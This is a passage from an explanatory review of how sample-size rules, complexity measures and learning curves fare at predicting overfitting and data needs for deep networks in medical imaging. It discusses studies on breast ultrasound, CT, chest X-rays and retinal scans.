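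Shoham and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this sum determines the expected gap in loss when the training set is large. The main condition is that the network's stated probabilities are accurate, so that 80% of the X-rays it calls 80% likely to show pneumonia do show it. Otherwise, the gap also depends on a second factor, which compares the network's errors with its stated uncertainty. An overfitted network makes almost no errors on its training set, so one cannot estimate this factor from the training data. Shoham and colleagues conclude that one cannot estimate the gap when a network overfits, which is when a hospital would most want the estimate.

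### Breast ultrasound

All of these studies used photographs of everyday objects or digits. Vakanski and Xian (2021), in *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis*, tested 25 measures on networks that classify breast tumours in ultrasound images as benign or malignant. They varied only the depth, using seven architectures with 68,000 to 152 million parameters. They trained each one 20 times, giving 140 networks per experiment.

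The first experiment used 3,574 images and trained every network to 1% training error without regularisers. The second used 562 images and was closer to medical practice, with early stopping, dropout and batch normalisation. Here are the rank correlations for four of the measures.

| Measure | 3,574 images: correlation with gap | 562 images: correlation with gap | 562 images: correlation with test error |
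|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.280 | 0.331 | −0.485 |
| Product of spectral norms | 0.406 | 0.275 | −0.516 |
| Path norm | 0.234 | −0.023 | 0.164 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.491 | −0.372 | 0.381 |

The correlation with the gap changed sign between the two experiments for 21 of the 25 measures. The experiments differed in several ways, so it is unclear which difference caused the changes. The correlation for the spectral norms had the wrong sign in the 2019 study of photographs but the right sign here.

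The accuracy figures from the second experiment help to explain the change. Each network trained on 60% of the 562 images, or about 337.

| Parameters | Parameters per training image | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67,968 | 200 | 65.1 | 61.9 | 3.2 |
| 1,212,384 | 3,600 | 73.8 | 68.5 | 5.3 |
| 19,423,200 | 57,600 | 86.8 | 75.0 | 11.8 |
| 76,570,592 | 227,000 | 89.0 | 77.4 | 11.6 |
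| 152,068,064 | 451,000 | 89.4 | 74.8 | 14.7 |

The smallest network had the smallest gap because it could barely learn the task. Its test accuracy was 15 points below that of a network with more than a thousand times as many parameters. A hospital that chose the network with the smallest gap, or the fewest parameters per image, would have picked the worst classifier. The results varied by about four to seven points between runs, so the difference between the two largest networks may be due to chance. The overall rise in accuracy is clear.

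Vakanski and Xian conclude that the sharpness measure in the first table was the most consistent of the 25. They judged the measures against the gap in the first experiment and against test error in the second. Test error is what matters to patients, so the change is reasonable, but it means the measure did not predict the gap consistently.

A third experiment used the same 562 images but also trained the networks to outline the tumours. Test accuracy for the 19-million-parameter classifier rose from 75.0% to 81.6%. The learning rate also changed, so the outlining may not explain all of the gain. The number of images and the size of the classifier were the same in both experiments, so the improvement could not have been predicted from either.

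### Forecasts before training and measurements after it

Dziugaite and colleagues distinguish measures by the information needed to calculate them. Some require only the architecture and the number of training examples, so a hospital could calculate them before collecting any X-rays. Sharpness, margins and norms require the trained weights, so, like compression bounds, they can't be used to forecast the gap before training.

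Even measures that use the trained weights are unreliable, and a forecast based on architecture and sample size has less information, since it doesn't use the weights, the labels or, often, the training settings. The studies tested forecasts of this kind, including parameter count, VC dimension and parameters per image, and they did badly. A better formula would still give the same forecast for networks that share an architecture and a training set, yet such networks in the competition differed by up to 20 points in test accuracy.

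A hospital that has labelled images but has not yet trained a network has an intermediate option. Zhang and Louis recommend a bound based on the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training labels, a form of the marginal likelihood that Wilson and Izmailov calculated. The bound ranked digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 in the correct order of difficulty, rose smoothly as they corrupted more labels, and came close to the actual test errors. It does not depend on the optimiser or learning rate, so it is stable but cannot capture their effects. The calculation replaces the network with a Gaussian process, so it also misses any benefit from features that the network learns during training. It still requires labelled images from the task itself, not just the number of them.

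## Sample-size rules used in medical imaging

Researchers have to choose a sample size before they have a trained network to measure, and journal reviewers have to judge whether a finished study used enough images. Both rely on rules of thumb, most of which come from work on models far smaller than current networks.

### Where the rules come from

*Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2026) traces the rule of ten training examples per parameter to a 1989 article by Abu-Mostafa on information theory and neural networks.

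Medical statisticians usually count events per variable. The events are the patients in the smaller of the two outcome groups, and the variables are the coefficients the model estimates, excluding its constant. If 80 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, a minimum of ten events per variable allows up to eight coefficients. This minimum goes back to a 1996 study by Peduzzi and colleagues, who simulated logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted predictors and converts the total into a probability.

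In *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* (2016), van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues found weak support for the rule that a model needs at least ten events per variable. Of two earlier simulation studies, one had found severe problems mainly between two and four events per variable, and the other had found that substantial problems could remain above ten. Van Smeden and colleagues ran 465 scenarios and traced part of this disagreement to how researchers had handled simulated datasets in which the predictors separate the two groups of patients perfectly, which makes the coefficients grow without limit. The fitting method also mattered. With 15 to 30 events per variable, ordinary fitting exaggerated the coefficients by 7.8% on average, and a standard correction cut this to 0.1% with the same patients.

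Reviewers of machine learning studies often want more than 200 events per variable, a figure that *Prediction models for the prediction of unplanned hospital admissions* repeats. It probably comes from *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry* (van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg, 2014). They took three groups of patients with 7 to 12 predictors each, enlarged the groups by copying, and fitted five kinds of model to samples of increasing size. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

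Logistic regression reached a stable AUC at about 20 to 50 events per variable. Neural networks, support vector machines and random forests (averages of many decision trees) still had a clearly higher AUC on the patients used for fitting than on other patients, even above 200 events per variable. To bring the gap between these two AUCs below 0.01, logistic regression needed 55 to 127 events per variable in most of the simulations based on head and neck cancer, but only 18 to 23 in those based on brain injury. Despite their large gap, random forests predicted about as well as logistic regression on new patients.

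Another rule sets the number of examples per class. *Machine learning modeling practices to support the principles of AI and ethics* (Thomas, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) gives a range of 50 to 1,000, or 100 to 2,000 examples in total for a yes-or-no diagnosis, and adds that no single approach suits every model. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, well above that range, but there was still a huge gap between training and test performance when the labels were random.

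Many studies use as many patients as similar studies did. Landau and Kiryati (2019), in *Dataset Growth in Medical Image Analysis Research*, counted the patients in 907 papers from MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing. Between 2011 and 2018 the median number of patients rose from 23 to 67 for MRI, from 17 to 72 for CT, and from 15 to 191 for functional MRI, which records brain activity. They suggest that referees enforce an unwritten and rising minimum. The growth is consistent with that, but they did not examine rejected papers, and larger public datasets could have produced the same trend. For example, *Early Lung Cancer Detection via AI-Enhanced CT Image Processing Software* based its sample size on the number of cases in two public repositories, 160 and 110, and justified it on the grounds that similar studies had obtained good results.

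### A formula for regression models

Riley and colleagues replaced events per variable with a calculation, which the software package pmsampsize carries out. Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, describe its three conditions. The strictest is usually the one on shrinkage. A regression fitted to few patients makes predictions that are too extreme, and shrinkage is the factor that would correct its coefficients. The calculation requires a factor S of at least 0.9, which means a correction of no more than 10%. For a model with P parameters, this takes

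$$n = \frac{P}{(S-1)\,\ln(1 - R^2/S)}$$

patients, where R² measures how much the predictors are expected to improve the fit. The researcher has to guess R² in advance, usually from the AUC of earlier models.

A second condition limits the difference between R² on the fitted patients and R² on new patients to 0.05. The remaining condition requires enough patients to estimate the average risk to within five percentage points. For any model, that takes 385 patients if half of them have the disease and 246 if 80% do.

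### How often studies justify their size

A 2019 systematic review of machine learning in medical imaging, covering literature up to 2018, found only four articles that discussed how to determine a sample size and another 18 that tested how sample size affected performance. *Data-Efficient Deep Learning* cites the review as evidence that rigorous sample-size criteria are lacking.

Later reviews found little improvement. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Overlooked and underpowered*, examined 116 radiomics studies from seven leading radiology journals in 2023. In radiomics, software extracts measurements such as texture and shape from images, and a model uses a selection of them. Eleven studies justified their sample size, and six of those had calculated it beforehand. The median training set had 150 patients, and the median final model had 14 predictors.

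Forty-six studies had at least ten events per variable, but only 12 trained on enough patients to meet all three of Riley's conditions. Even counting the test patients, 74 studies had too few to estimate the average risk precisely. These figures overstate how adequate the samples were, because Zhong and colleagues counted only the predictors in the final model, and radiomics software typically extracts hundreds before selection. Zhong and colleagues also excluded studies that used only deep learning. Tsegaye, Snell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about machine learning in cancer care in *Larger sample sizes are needed when developing a clinical prediction model*.

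The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) updated the guidance on reporting clinical prediction models to cover machine learning. The *TRIPOD+AI Checklist* requires authors to explain how they arrived at the study size and why it was sufficient, but it does not set a number.

### Ten images per parameter for a DenseNet-121

DenseNet-121, a convolutional network popular in medical imaging, has about 8 million parameters with its original 1,000-class output layer and about 7 million with a two-class one. A rule of ten images per parameter would therefore require 70 to 80 million images. According to *Challenges for machine learning in clinical translation of big data imaging studies* (2021), the largest imaging datasets include tens of thousands of people, and researchers commonly regard a thousand images as a lot.

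Under the same rule, a hospital with 50,000 X-rays could train a network with at most 5,000 parameters. The smallest of the breast ultrasound networks that Vakanski and Xian compared had 68,000 parameters and was too small to learn its task well.

Researchers have reported good results with a tiny fraction of the images that the rule requires. *A comprehensive review of methods based on deep learning* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) describes networks that recognise foot ulcers in people with diabetes. One had an AUC of 0.961 with 292 images. Another system, which combined three networks including DenseNet-201, a larger relative of DenseNet-121, was more than 97% accurate with 400 images. Results from such small collections are uncertain and may not hold at other hospitals. But the rule requires about 180 million images for DenseNet-201 alone, which would be far too many even if the true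 requirement were a thousand times what these researchers used.

### The CT study that counted 21 parameters

In *Development and external validation of a mixed-effects deep learning model*, Bridge, Meng and colleagues (2023) tried to make the regression formula work for a deep network that detects COVID-19 in chest CT scans. The network takes 20 slices from each scan, and a convolutional network, Inception V3, turns each slice into 2,048 features. The next layer condenses these to one number per slice and adds a learned offset for each slice position. The final layer uses 20 weights and a constant to convert the 20 numbers into a probability.

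Bridge and colleagues proposed treating this final layer as the model and everything before it as feature extraction. They entered 21 parameters into pmsampsize, assumed an AUC of 0.8 and that 80% of patients had COVID-19, and got a minimum of 923 patients. The shrinkage formula gives the same minimum, because these assumptions imply an R² of about 0.183, which requires about 44 patients per parameter. If they had assumed an AUC of 0.9, the minimum would have been about 530.

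The calculation would be sound if the earlier layers had been fixed in advance, because the 20 numbers would then be ordinary predictors. Bridge and colleagues started from a network trained on ImageNet, but they went on to train all the layers on the CT scans. The 20 numbers were therefore themselves fitted to the patients' diagnoses. Moving the line between "model" and "feature extraction" changes the answer enormously:

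| Layers counted as the model | Parameters | Minimum patients |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 21 | 923 |
| Final layer and the layer that condenses the slices | about 2,100 | about 92,000 |
| Whole network | about 22 million | about 960 million |

The number of scans the network trained on is unclear. The text gives 923 patients, while a table gives 169 healthy scans and 856 with COVID-19, a total of 1,025. But the whole Moscow dataset had 1,110 scans, and 370 were held back for choosing the best version of the network, which leaves 740. The 856 is most likely the number of COVID-19 scans in the whole dataset, in which case the network trained on fewer patients than the study's own minimum.

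The network that Bridge and colleagues trained on Moscow scans still did well on 796 scans from Chinese hospitals, with an AUC of 0.930. They also trained three earlier designs on the same Moscow scans, as well as a version of their own network without the offsets for slice position.

| Network | AUC on held-back Moscow scans | AUC on Chinese scans |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0.936 | 0.930 |
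| COVNet | 0.935 | 0.808 |
| Bai and colleagues' network | 0.731 | 0.805 |
| CoviNet | 0.801 | 0.651 |
| Full network without the offsets | 0.494 | 0.630 |

The last row shows that removing the offsets lowers the AUC on the Chinese scans from 0.930 to 0.630. The final layer still has 21 parameters, so the calculated minimum is still 923 patients. According to the published formula, the offsets only add a constant to the final score, and the last layer could add that constant itself. Both versions can therefore represent the same functions, so the difference must have arisen during training, possibly from a single failed run.

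The good result on the Chinese scans shows that a network with millions of parameters can learn a useful rule from roughly a thousand patients. It doesn't show that 923 was the right minimum, because Bridge and colleagues did not train on smaller or larger samples. The Chinese scans were also not entirely new to the project, since the team had trained on them instead in early experiments. That earlier network looked promising on held-back Chinese scans but did no better than guessing on outside data. It had learned from the area around the image, which differed between the healthy and infected groups, and no sample-size formula would have revealed this problem.

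### What the formulas leave out

Counting parameters works in ordinary regression because each coefficient is one degree of freedom, an independent way for the fit to adjust to the data. It fails for overparameterised models, where a minimum-norm regression has only as many degrees of freedom as patients. The rule of ten examples per parameter can also be far too lenient, since it would require only ten examples to train the one-parameter sine-wave classifier.

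The number of images is as ambiguous as the number of parameters. If the CT network trained on 740 patients, its training set contained 14,800 slices, but slices from one patient show the same lungs, scanner settings and diagnosis. When estimating an average, n images in groups of m give about the same precision as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent images, where ρ is the correlation between images in a group. With groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.9, the 14,800 slices are equivalent to about 820 independent ones. The formula is only a rough guide to training, but it shows why cutting scans into slices doesn't multiply a study's sample size. Bridge and colleagues correctly counted patients, as did Landau and Kiryati.

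Fertility clinics usually have several embryos from each couple. Kragh and Karstoft (2021), in *Embryo selection with artificial intelligence*, warn that the images and outcomes of these embryos are correlated, so researchers should keep all of a couple's embryos in either the training set or the test set. They also reject any universal training-set size, because overfitting depends on regularisation and pretraining on other images as well as on the number of parameters. A network that adjusts only a few pretrained parameters may need only a small labelled set, while one that learns all its parameters from scratch may need a very large one.

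The simpler rules also ignore the difficulty of the task. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues describe a foot-ulcer study that used the same 1,459 images for two tasks. The AUC was 0.997 for detecting poor blood supply, which was present in 210 images, and 0.889 for detecting infection, which was present in 628. A rule based on event counts would have predicted a higher AUC for infection. The team used a deeper network for infection, but Zhang and colleagues do not suggest in their summary that this caused the lower score.

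Riley's calculation accounts for task difficulty through the expected AUC. It accounts for label noise the same way, since wrong labels lower the AUC a model can reach. But the researcher has to supply the expected AUC before training, and for a new task it is a guess.

### Where the calculations help

Sample size still matters. For a logistic regression with a dozen measurements chosen in advance, Riley's conditions are a clear improvement on the rule of ten events per variable, although Shamsutdinova and colleagues note that such formulas can still underestimate the sample needed. The condition on average risk does not depend on the number of parameters, so it is a reasonable minimum for a deep network whose output doctors will read as a probability. Most of the radiomics studies did not meet this condition.

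Small samples also make results less consistent, because averages, spreads and correlations vary more between small groups of patients than between large ones. Two hospitals with 100 patients each can therefore end up with very different models. Deep networks vary further with their random starting weights, even when trained on identical data. According to *Challenges for machine learning in clinical translation of big data imaging studies*, they may also need more images than simpler methods because they have to learn which features to use as well as how to combine them.

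Shamsutdinova and colleagues distinguish two targets. Suppose 100 hospitals each trained the same kind of model on 500 of their own patients, all drawn from the same population. They would meet a mean-based target if their average performance was good enough, even if many of them fell short. They would meet an assurance target only if, say, at least 80 of the 100 succeeded. A hospital that will train one model should care more about the assurance target, which requires more patients, especially for methods as variable as deep networks.

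Their software estimates the sample size needed by simulating patients, fitting the chosen model many times and tracing how performance changes with sample size. This works for any type of model, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on how realistic the simulated patients are. Realistic chest X-rays are much harder to simulate than a table of ages and blood pressures, so for images it is usually more practical to trace performance by training on increasing shares of the real data.

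## Training on part of the data: learning curves for medical images

A hospital with some labelled X-rays can measure how its model's performance changes with sample size. It sets aside a fixed test set, trains the same network on, say, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 of the remaining images, and plots a learning curve of test performance against the number of training images. Unlike a rule of thumb, this curve reflects the hospital's own images, labels, network and training settings. Researchers fit a formula to the points and extend the fitted curve to estimate how many images a better model would need.

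### Fitting and extending a curve

The usual formula is a power law. For test error, it is

$$\text{error}(n) = c + \frac{b}{n^{\gamma}}$$

where n is the number of training images, c is the error that would remain with unlimited images, and b and γ set how far and how fast the error falls towards c. Suppose the hospital measures errors of 20%, 16% and 13% with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 images. The first doubling gained four points and the second three, which is three quarters as much. A power law assumes that each further doubling gains three quarters as much as the one before. Those future gains add up to nine points, so the error would level off at 4%.

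This forecast is fragile. The table shows what happens if the last measurement changes by half a point.

| Measured error with 2,000 images | Error with unlimited images, from the fit | Images needed for 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | −12%, which is impossible | 3,500 |
| 13% | 4% | 5,300 |
| 13.5% | 9.3% | 30,000 |

With 1,000 test images, chance alone typically moves a measured error of 13% by about one percentage point. Using the same test images at every training-set size cancels some of this noise, and repeating each training run on a new random subset reduces the noise from training. Even so, three training-set sizes are too few for a reliable forecast.

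### CT slices and retinal scans

Cho, Lee and colleagues (2015) made early use of the method in medical deep learning in *How much data is needed to train a medical image deep learning*. They trained GoogLeNet, a 22-layer convolutional network, to recognise which of six body regions a CT slice shows. They used 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 slices per region, repeated each run ten times, and tested on 6,000 other slices. Average accuracy was 8% with five slices per region, 77% with 50 and 95.7% with 200. The 8% figure is below the 17% expected from guessing because they counted a slice as correct only if the network gave the right region a probability above 95%.

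Cho and colleagues fitted a power law with a ceiling of 100% accuracy, giving most weight to the two largest samples because those results varied least. The curve predicted 98% accuracy with 1,000 slices per region, and the measured accuracy was 97.25%, which is a good forecast for a fivefold increase in data. Their estimate that 99.5% accuracy would take 4,092 slices per region is much less reliable. Between 200 and 1,000 slices, the measured error fell only from 4.3% to 2.75%. If it continued to fall at the same power-law rate, 99.5% accuracy would take about 420,000 slices per region. A forecast error of less than one percentage point at 1,000 slices therefore changes the estimate about a hundredfold.

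Telling a brain from a pelvis is also easier than most diagnoses. Rokem, Wu and Lee (2017), in *Assessment of the need for separate test set*, studied a harder task, distinguishing retinas with age-related macular degeneration from healthy ones on optical coherence tomography scans, which are cross-sectional images of the retina. They set aside 10% of the images for testing, with no patient in both the training and test sets, and trained a network 11 times on each of 4%, 8%, 16%, 32%, 64% and 100% of the rest. Accuracy rose from about 73% with 4% of the data to about 86% with all of it. They estimated from a fitted curve that about a fifth of the data, or roughly 20,000 images from 1,800 patients, was enough to reach 95% of the maximum accuracy.

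The 95% figure means an accuracy of about 82%, so the smaller training set leads to nearly a third more mistakes than the full one. Rokem and colleagues also fixed the top of their curve at the accuracy they had measured with all the data, so the curve can't show whether more patients would help. They concluded that about 87% was the limit for these data and this method, but their earlier network for the same task, with the same basic design, had reached 89%.

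The networks showed little sign of overfitting, even when trained on the smallest subsets. Each network kept the weights that performed best on a separate validation set, and its accuracy on the test set was on average no lower than on the validation set. The results of 11 networks trained on the same 4% subset varied about as much as those of networks trained on 11 different subsets. With few images, much of the variation therefore came from the randomness of training and not from which patients were in the sample.

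### Similar image counts, opposite gaps

Cho and Rokem each studied one network on one task. In *CNN Sample-Size Effects Across Biomedical Datasets*, Sgarro, Mendikowski and colleagues (2026) ran the same experiment on 39 networks and four tasks. The networks had one, two or three convolutional layers with 16, 32 or 64 filters per layer, which works out to roughly 5,000 to 94,000 parameters based on the published settings. They trained every network from scratch on 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of each training set, five times each, for 5,460 runs in total. At each size they drew a new random subset for every run but kept the test images the same.

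The training sets contained 70% of each collection, and the test sets 20%. For each network, the team compared test accuracy after training on the full training set with the best test accuracy at any training-set size. The table shows how many networks were more than two points below their best when trained on the full set.

| Task | Training images | Networks that lost more than two points | Largest loss (points) |
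|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours on MRI, three types | about 2,145 | 28 of 39 (72%) | 29.8 |
| Children's chest X-rays: normal, bacterial or viral pneumonia | about 4,099 | 25 of 39 (64%) | 22.0 |
| Mammograms, benign or malignant | about 2,122 | 7 of 39 (18%) | 6.4 |
| Skin lesions, three types | about 1,925 | 2 of 39 (5%) | 9.1 |

As the share of training data used rose from 5% to 100%, the gap between training and test accuracy shrank from 9.8 to 1.8 points for skin lesions but grew from 13.0 to 29.4 points for brain tumours. The two training sets differ in size by only about 11%, and the networks and settings were the same. A rule based on the number of images, or on images per parameter, would have predicted nearly the same gap for both tasks.

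A poor classifier can also have a small gap. Two thirds of the skin images show ordinary moles, so a network that called every lesion a mole would get 67% right in both training and testing, with a gap close to zero. Sgarro and colleagues describe the training accuracy on skin lesions as flat and high, but their largest network is about the size of the smallest network that Vakanski and Xian tested on breast ultrasound. That network had a small gap because it could barely learn its task.

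Some of the losses could also be due to chance. The calculation compares the best of seven noisy results with the last one, so it tends to show a loss even where there is none. If accuracy had stopped changing with sample size and each average varied by 1.5 points, the best of seven would still beat the last by about two points on average. This could explain the few losses for skin lesions and some of those for mammograms, but not losses of 20 or 30 points.

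### Overfitting or failed training?

Nineteen of the brain-tumour networks peaked at 60% of the data and then each lost exactly 23.3 points. Networks of different sizes would be unlikely to lose identical amounts if each had memorised its training scans, so the drop probably has another cause.

The 23.3-point loss on the brain scans matches the difference in accuracy between two networks that each give one answer for every scan. A test set with a fifth of each tumour type has 285 gliomas, 142 meningiomas and 186 pituitary tumours, or 613 scans in all. A network that calls every scan a glioma gets 46.5% right, and one that calls every scan a meningioma gets 23.2%. The largest loss on the chest X-rays, 22.0 points, also matches the difference between the shares of bacterial and viral pneumonia. These matches don't prove that the networks gave the same answer for every image, but they fit that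 explanation better than overfitting. Each figure is an average of five runs, so all five would have had to fail in the same way, which would suggest a systematic fault.

A network that always gives one answer should do equally badly on its training images, so this doesn't yet explain the 29-point gap. Batch normalisation may explain it. During training, it rescales signals using the current batch, which had only 16 images here. Afterwards, it uses averages stored during training. If the two differ too much, a network can look accurate during training but do badly when tested. Sgarro and colleagues say their design can't establish why accuracy fell. Their code and data are public, so other researchers could check by looking at the individual predictions.

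Double descent is a less likely cause, because the networks stopped training when validation results stopped improving, and Nakkiran and colleagues never saw more data hurt a network that stopped at its best point. The team split the data by image, so images of the same patient may have ended up in both the training and test sets. Such overlap usually raises test accuracy and narrows the gap, so it would make the gap for brain tumours harder to explain.

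If training did fail, the study is weaker evidence that extra data cause overfitting. It is still evidence against relying on image counts, because the same procedure failed on about 2,100 brain scans but not on about 1,900 skin images. Sgarro and colleagues used neither data augmentation nor a network already trained on other images, so their results may not carry over to most medical projects, which use at least one of these.

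### Choosing a network from a small sample

Researchers often try many designs on a small part of their data and train only the best on all of it. To test this shortcut, Sgarro and colleagues ranked the 39 networks by test accuracy at each training-set size and compared each ranking with the one from the full data. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 like Kendall's, and wanted at least 0.75. The correlation was below 0.75 for every task at every size below 100%. Many values were close to zero or negative, such as −0.251 for skin lesions with 5% of the data and −0.127 for chest X-rays with 80%.

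The shortcut failed in these experiments, but the small samples may not be the reason. Small networks of similar design may perform almost equally well, so that their order is mostly chance at any sample size. Training all 39 networks twice on the full data and comparing the two rankings would test this. If those rankings also disagreed, the low correlations would mean only that the networks' performance was too similar to rank.

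A small sample can be enough to choose between methods when their results differ more. Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *How Many Labels Are Enough?*, compared nine ways of choosing which medical images experts should label next. The best method needed an estimated 435 labels to recognise the standard views in fetal ultrasound with 85% accuracy, and the worst needed an estimated 2,418. For this task and for skin lesions, curves fitted to 20% of the data led to the same choice of method as curves fitted to all of it.

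Sgarro and colleagues suggest four rough bands. Results are unstable below 20% of the training data, hard to interpret between 20% and 60%, and fairly stable between 60% and 80%. Above 80%, more data may do harm. They stress that the bands depend on the dataset. The percentages are also arbitrary, because they depend on how much data the researchers happened to collect. If the team had collected half as many chest X-rays, the 50% point would have been the 100% point, without any change in how the networks learn.

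### When more images stop helping

Double descent can flatten part of a learning curve, because a network of fixed size gets closer to its interpolation threshold as the training set grows. In *Examination of the Double Descent Phenomenon in Medical Imaging AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Emory University, Hatoum (2025) looked for this effect in DenseNet-121 trained to detect a single disease on chest X-rays. Hatoum varied the network's width, the number of training images, the disease and whether the network started from pretrained weights. At some sample sizes, the network was close to the threshold, and training on ten times as many images did not improve performance.

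Hatoum mainly challenges a rule of thumb from computer vision, that a network is safely overparameterised if it has many more parameters than training images. The measurements suggest that this rule can mislead in medical imaging. Hatoum also reports that harder diseases such as COVID-19 moved the threshold to the right and made the network overparameterised. This is puzzling because, in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, training sets that were harder to fit required larger networks, so a network of fixed size should become less overparameterised on a harder disease.

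Some learning curves have no flat stretch, even for huge networks trained on few images. Lee, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning for deep learning performance*, trained networks to outline polyps in colonoscopy images, using 50 training-set sizes from 14 to 700 images. The four networks had 6, 26, 104 and 417 million parameters. Apart from small fluctuations, the outlines kept improving with more images and more layers. The largest network, which had about 600,000 parameters per image, did best. Its overlap score was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match with the expert's outline. The same held for outlining brain tumours on up to 258 MRI scans.

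Image counts mean something different in outlining tasks, because an outlined image teaches a network much more than an image labelled only "yes" or "no". The expert's outline labels each of a polyp image's 65,536 pixels as polyp or not, although neighbouring pixels are far from independent. Gains became small beyond about 80% of the data in both tasks. *Optimal Training Positive Sample Size Determination for Deep Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a similar result for outlining multiple sclerosis on brain MRI, where performance improved as the training set grew from 10 to 200 samples, but not significantly from 200 to 800.

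### Starting from a pretrained network

Transfer learning starts from a network already trained on other data, which can change the number of labelled images needed by a factor of hundreds. In *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025) took four pretrained networks, kept their weights fixed, and trained only one final layer to detect each of 21 findings on chest X-rays. One network was a ResNet-50 trained on everyday photographs, and the other three were trained on about a million medical images or pairs of X-rays and text.

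For each finding, they trained on 5 to 50 positive cases, with five normal images per case, and repeated every run ten times. They then fitted a power law to the AUC and used it to calculate how many cases would give an AUC of 0.90. The table compares the ResNet-50 with XraySigLIP, one of the networks trained on X-rays and text.

| Finding | Cases needed with ResNet-50, predicted | Cases needed with XraySigLIP, predicted | Measured AUC of XraySigLIP with all cases |
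|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary fibrosis | 2,545 | 8 | 0.99 |
| Mass in the lung | over 1 million | 53 | 0.96 |
| Hiatal hernia | over 1 million | 120 | 0.93 |
| Enlarged heart | over 1 million | 2,365 | 0.86 |
| Collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | over 1 million | 67 | 0.81 |

A fixed minimum number of images can't work for every project. In the first row, the predicted requirement was about 300 times larger with one starting network than with the other, for the same finding, images and target. For XraySigLIP alone, it ranged from 8 cases for pulmonary fibrosis to over a million for a broken collarbone.

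Some of the forecasts are wrong. XraySigLIP was forecast to reach an AUC of 0.90 for atelectasis with 67 cases, but it reached only 0.81 with all the available cases. Atelectasis is common on chest X-rays, so a shortage of cases is unlikely to explain the gap. Nechaev and colleagues also required every fitted curve to level off at an AUC of at least 0.80, which makes the forecasts optimistic for findings that a network can barely detect. Predictions of more than a million cases come from extending a curve to at least 20,000 times the number of cases at its last point, so they mean only that the method is unlikely to work.

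XraySigLIP's pretraining text may also have given it an advantage. Software extracted the 21 labels from radiologists' reports, so if the pretraining text included reports from the same hospital, it already contained much of the information in the labels.

Pretraining doesn't stop a network from memorising its training data. Samala, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization error analysis for deep convolutional neural network with transfer learning*, adapted a pretrained network to tell malignant from benign masses on mammograms. They corrupted varying shares of the training data, then compared the AUC on training and test images and measured how far the weights had moved. They conclude that researchers have to adapt transfer learning to the size and quality of the training set to limit memorisation. The risk depends on how much of the network is trainable. Nechaev and colleagues trained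 one layer, about 2,000 parameters in the ResNet-50, whereas training every layer lets millions of parameters fit wrong labels.

### Estimates made before anyone labels an image

Plotting a learning curve requires labels, which are often the most expensive part of a medical dataset. In *Autoencoders for sample size estimation for fully connected neural network classifiers*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate the "minimum convergence sample" without labels. This is the smallest training set with which a network's expected AUC on new images is above 0.5, the level of guessing.

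One way to estimate how many images a classifier needs before it starts to learn is to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. Repeating this with more and more unlabelled images lowers the reconstruction error, quickly at first and then slowly. The estimate is the number of images at which the error curve bends most sharply. The idea is that a classifier of similar size should start to learn at about the sample size where the autoencoder starts to capture the structure of the images. For pneumonia on chest X-rays, the estimate was 1,024 images.

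On five collections of small greyscale images, mostly handwritten characters, the autoencoder's error explained between 75% and 92% of the variation in the classifier's AUC above the estimated minimum. It explained 50% for CIFAR-10 and only 0.2% for STL-10, a set of larger colour photographs with fewer labels. The method also covers only plain networks, and convolutional networks usually need fewer images. Gulamali and colleagues expect the method to extend to convolutional networks but did not test this.

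The estimate uses no labels, so label quality doesn't affect it. If a hospital assigned its pneumonia labels by coin toss, the autoencoder would still give an estimate of 1,024 images, although no number of images would be enough. In simulations, the method became less accurate as the team corrupted more labels. The target is also only an AUC just above 0.5, which is barely better than chance. The estimate is therefore a lower limit on the number of images needed to learn anything at all, and it doesn't measure the gap between training and test performance.

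Wang and colleagues used a formula from clinical trials to choose the number of decayed teeth for training networks on dental CT scans. The formula gave 263 teeth as the number needed to show that a test with 60% sensitivity (the share of decayed teeth it detects) is better than one with 50%. They then trained three networks on subsets of increasing size and found that performance was best at around 250 teeth, which they take as support for the formula.

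The agreement is probably a coincidence. The formula gives the number of cases a study needs to measure sensitivity, and it does not depend on the network or the images. The best network detected 93% of decayed teeth. With 93% in place of 60%, the formula gives about ten teeth, which is too few to train a network.

### How far to trust the extension

Forecasts are least reliable near the top of a learning curve, where each extra point of performance takes many more images. Machnio and colleagues fitted curves to the first 30% of the labels for four medical tasks. For a brain tumour classifier trained on labelled images chosen at random, they estimated from the curve that 95% accuracy would take 1,800 labels. But moving the target up and down by about five points changed the estimate by 7,107 labels, more than the 5,000 images in the training set.

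The fitted ceilings were often wrong too. For skin lesions, the curves for at least six of the nine labelling methods levelled off at 100% accuracy, but networks trained on all the images reached only 74% to 76%. For another method, the fitted ceiling was 54.7% but the network reached 68.7%, so a project that relied on this forecast would have abandoned the method too early. Shamsutdinova and colleagues also describe the accuracy of such extrapolations as variable, and mention better results when researchers added similar data from elsewhere to a small sample.

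All of these formulas assume that performance keeps improving with more data, but ever more slowly. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a large database of learning curves, shows that the curves break this assumption more often than researchers had thought. A fitted power law can't predict a flat stretch near the interpolation threshold or a sudden failure like the one in the brain-tumour networks, because the earlier points contain no sign of it.

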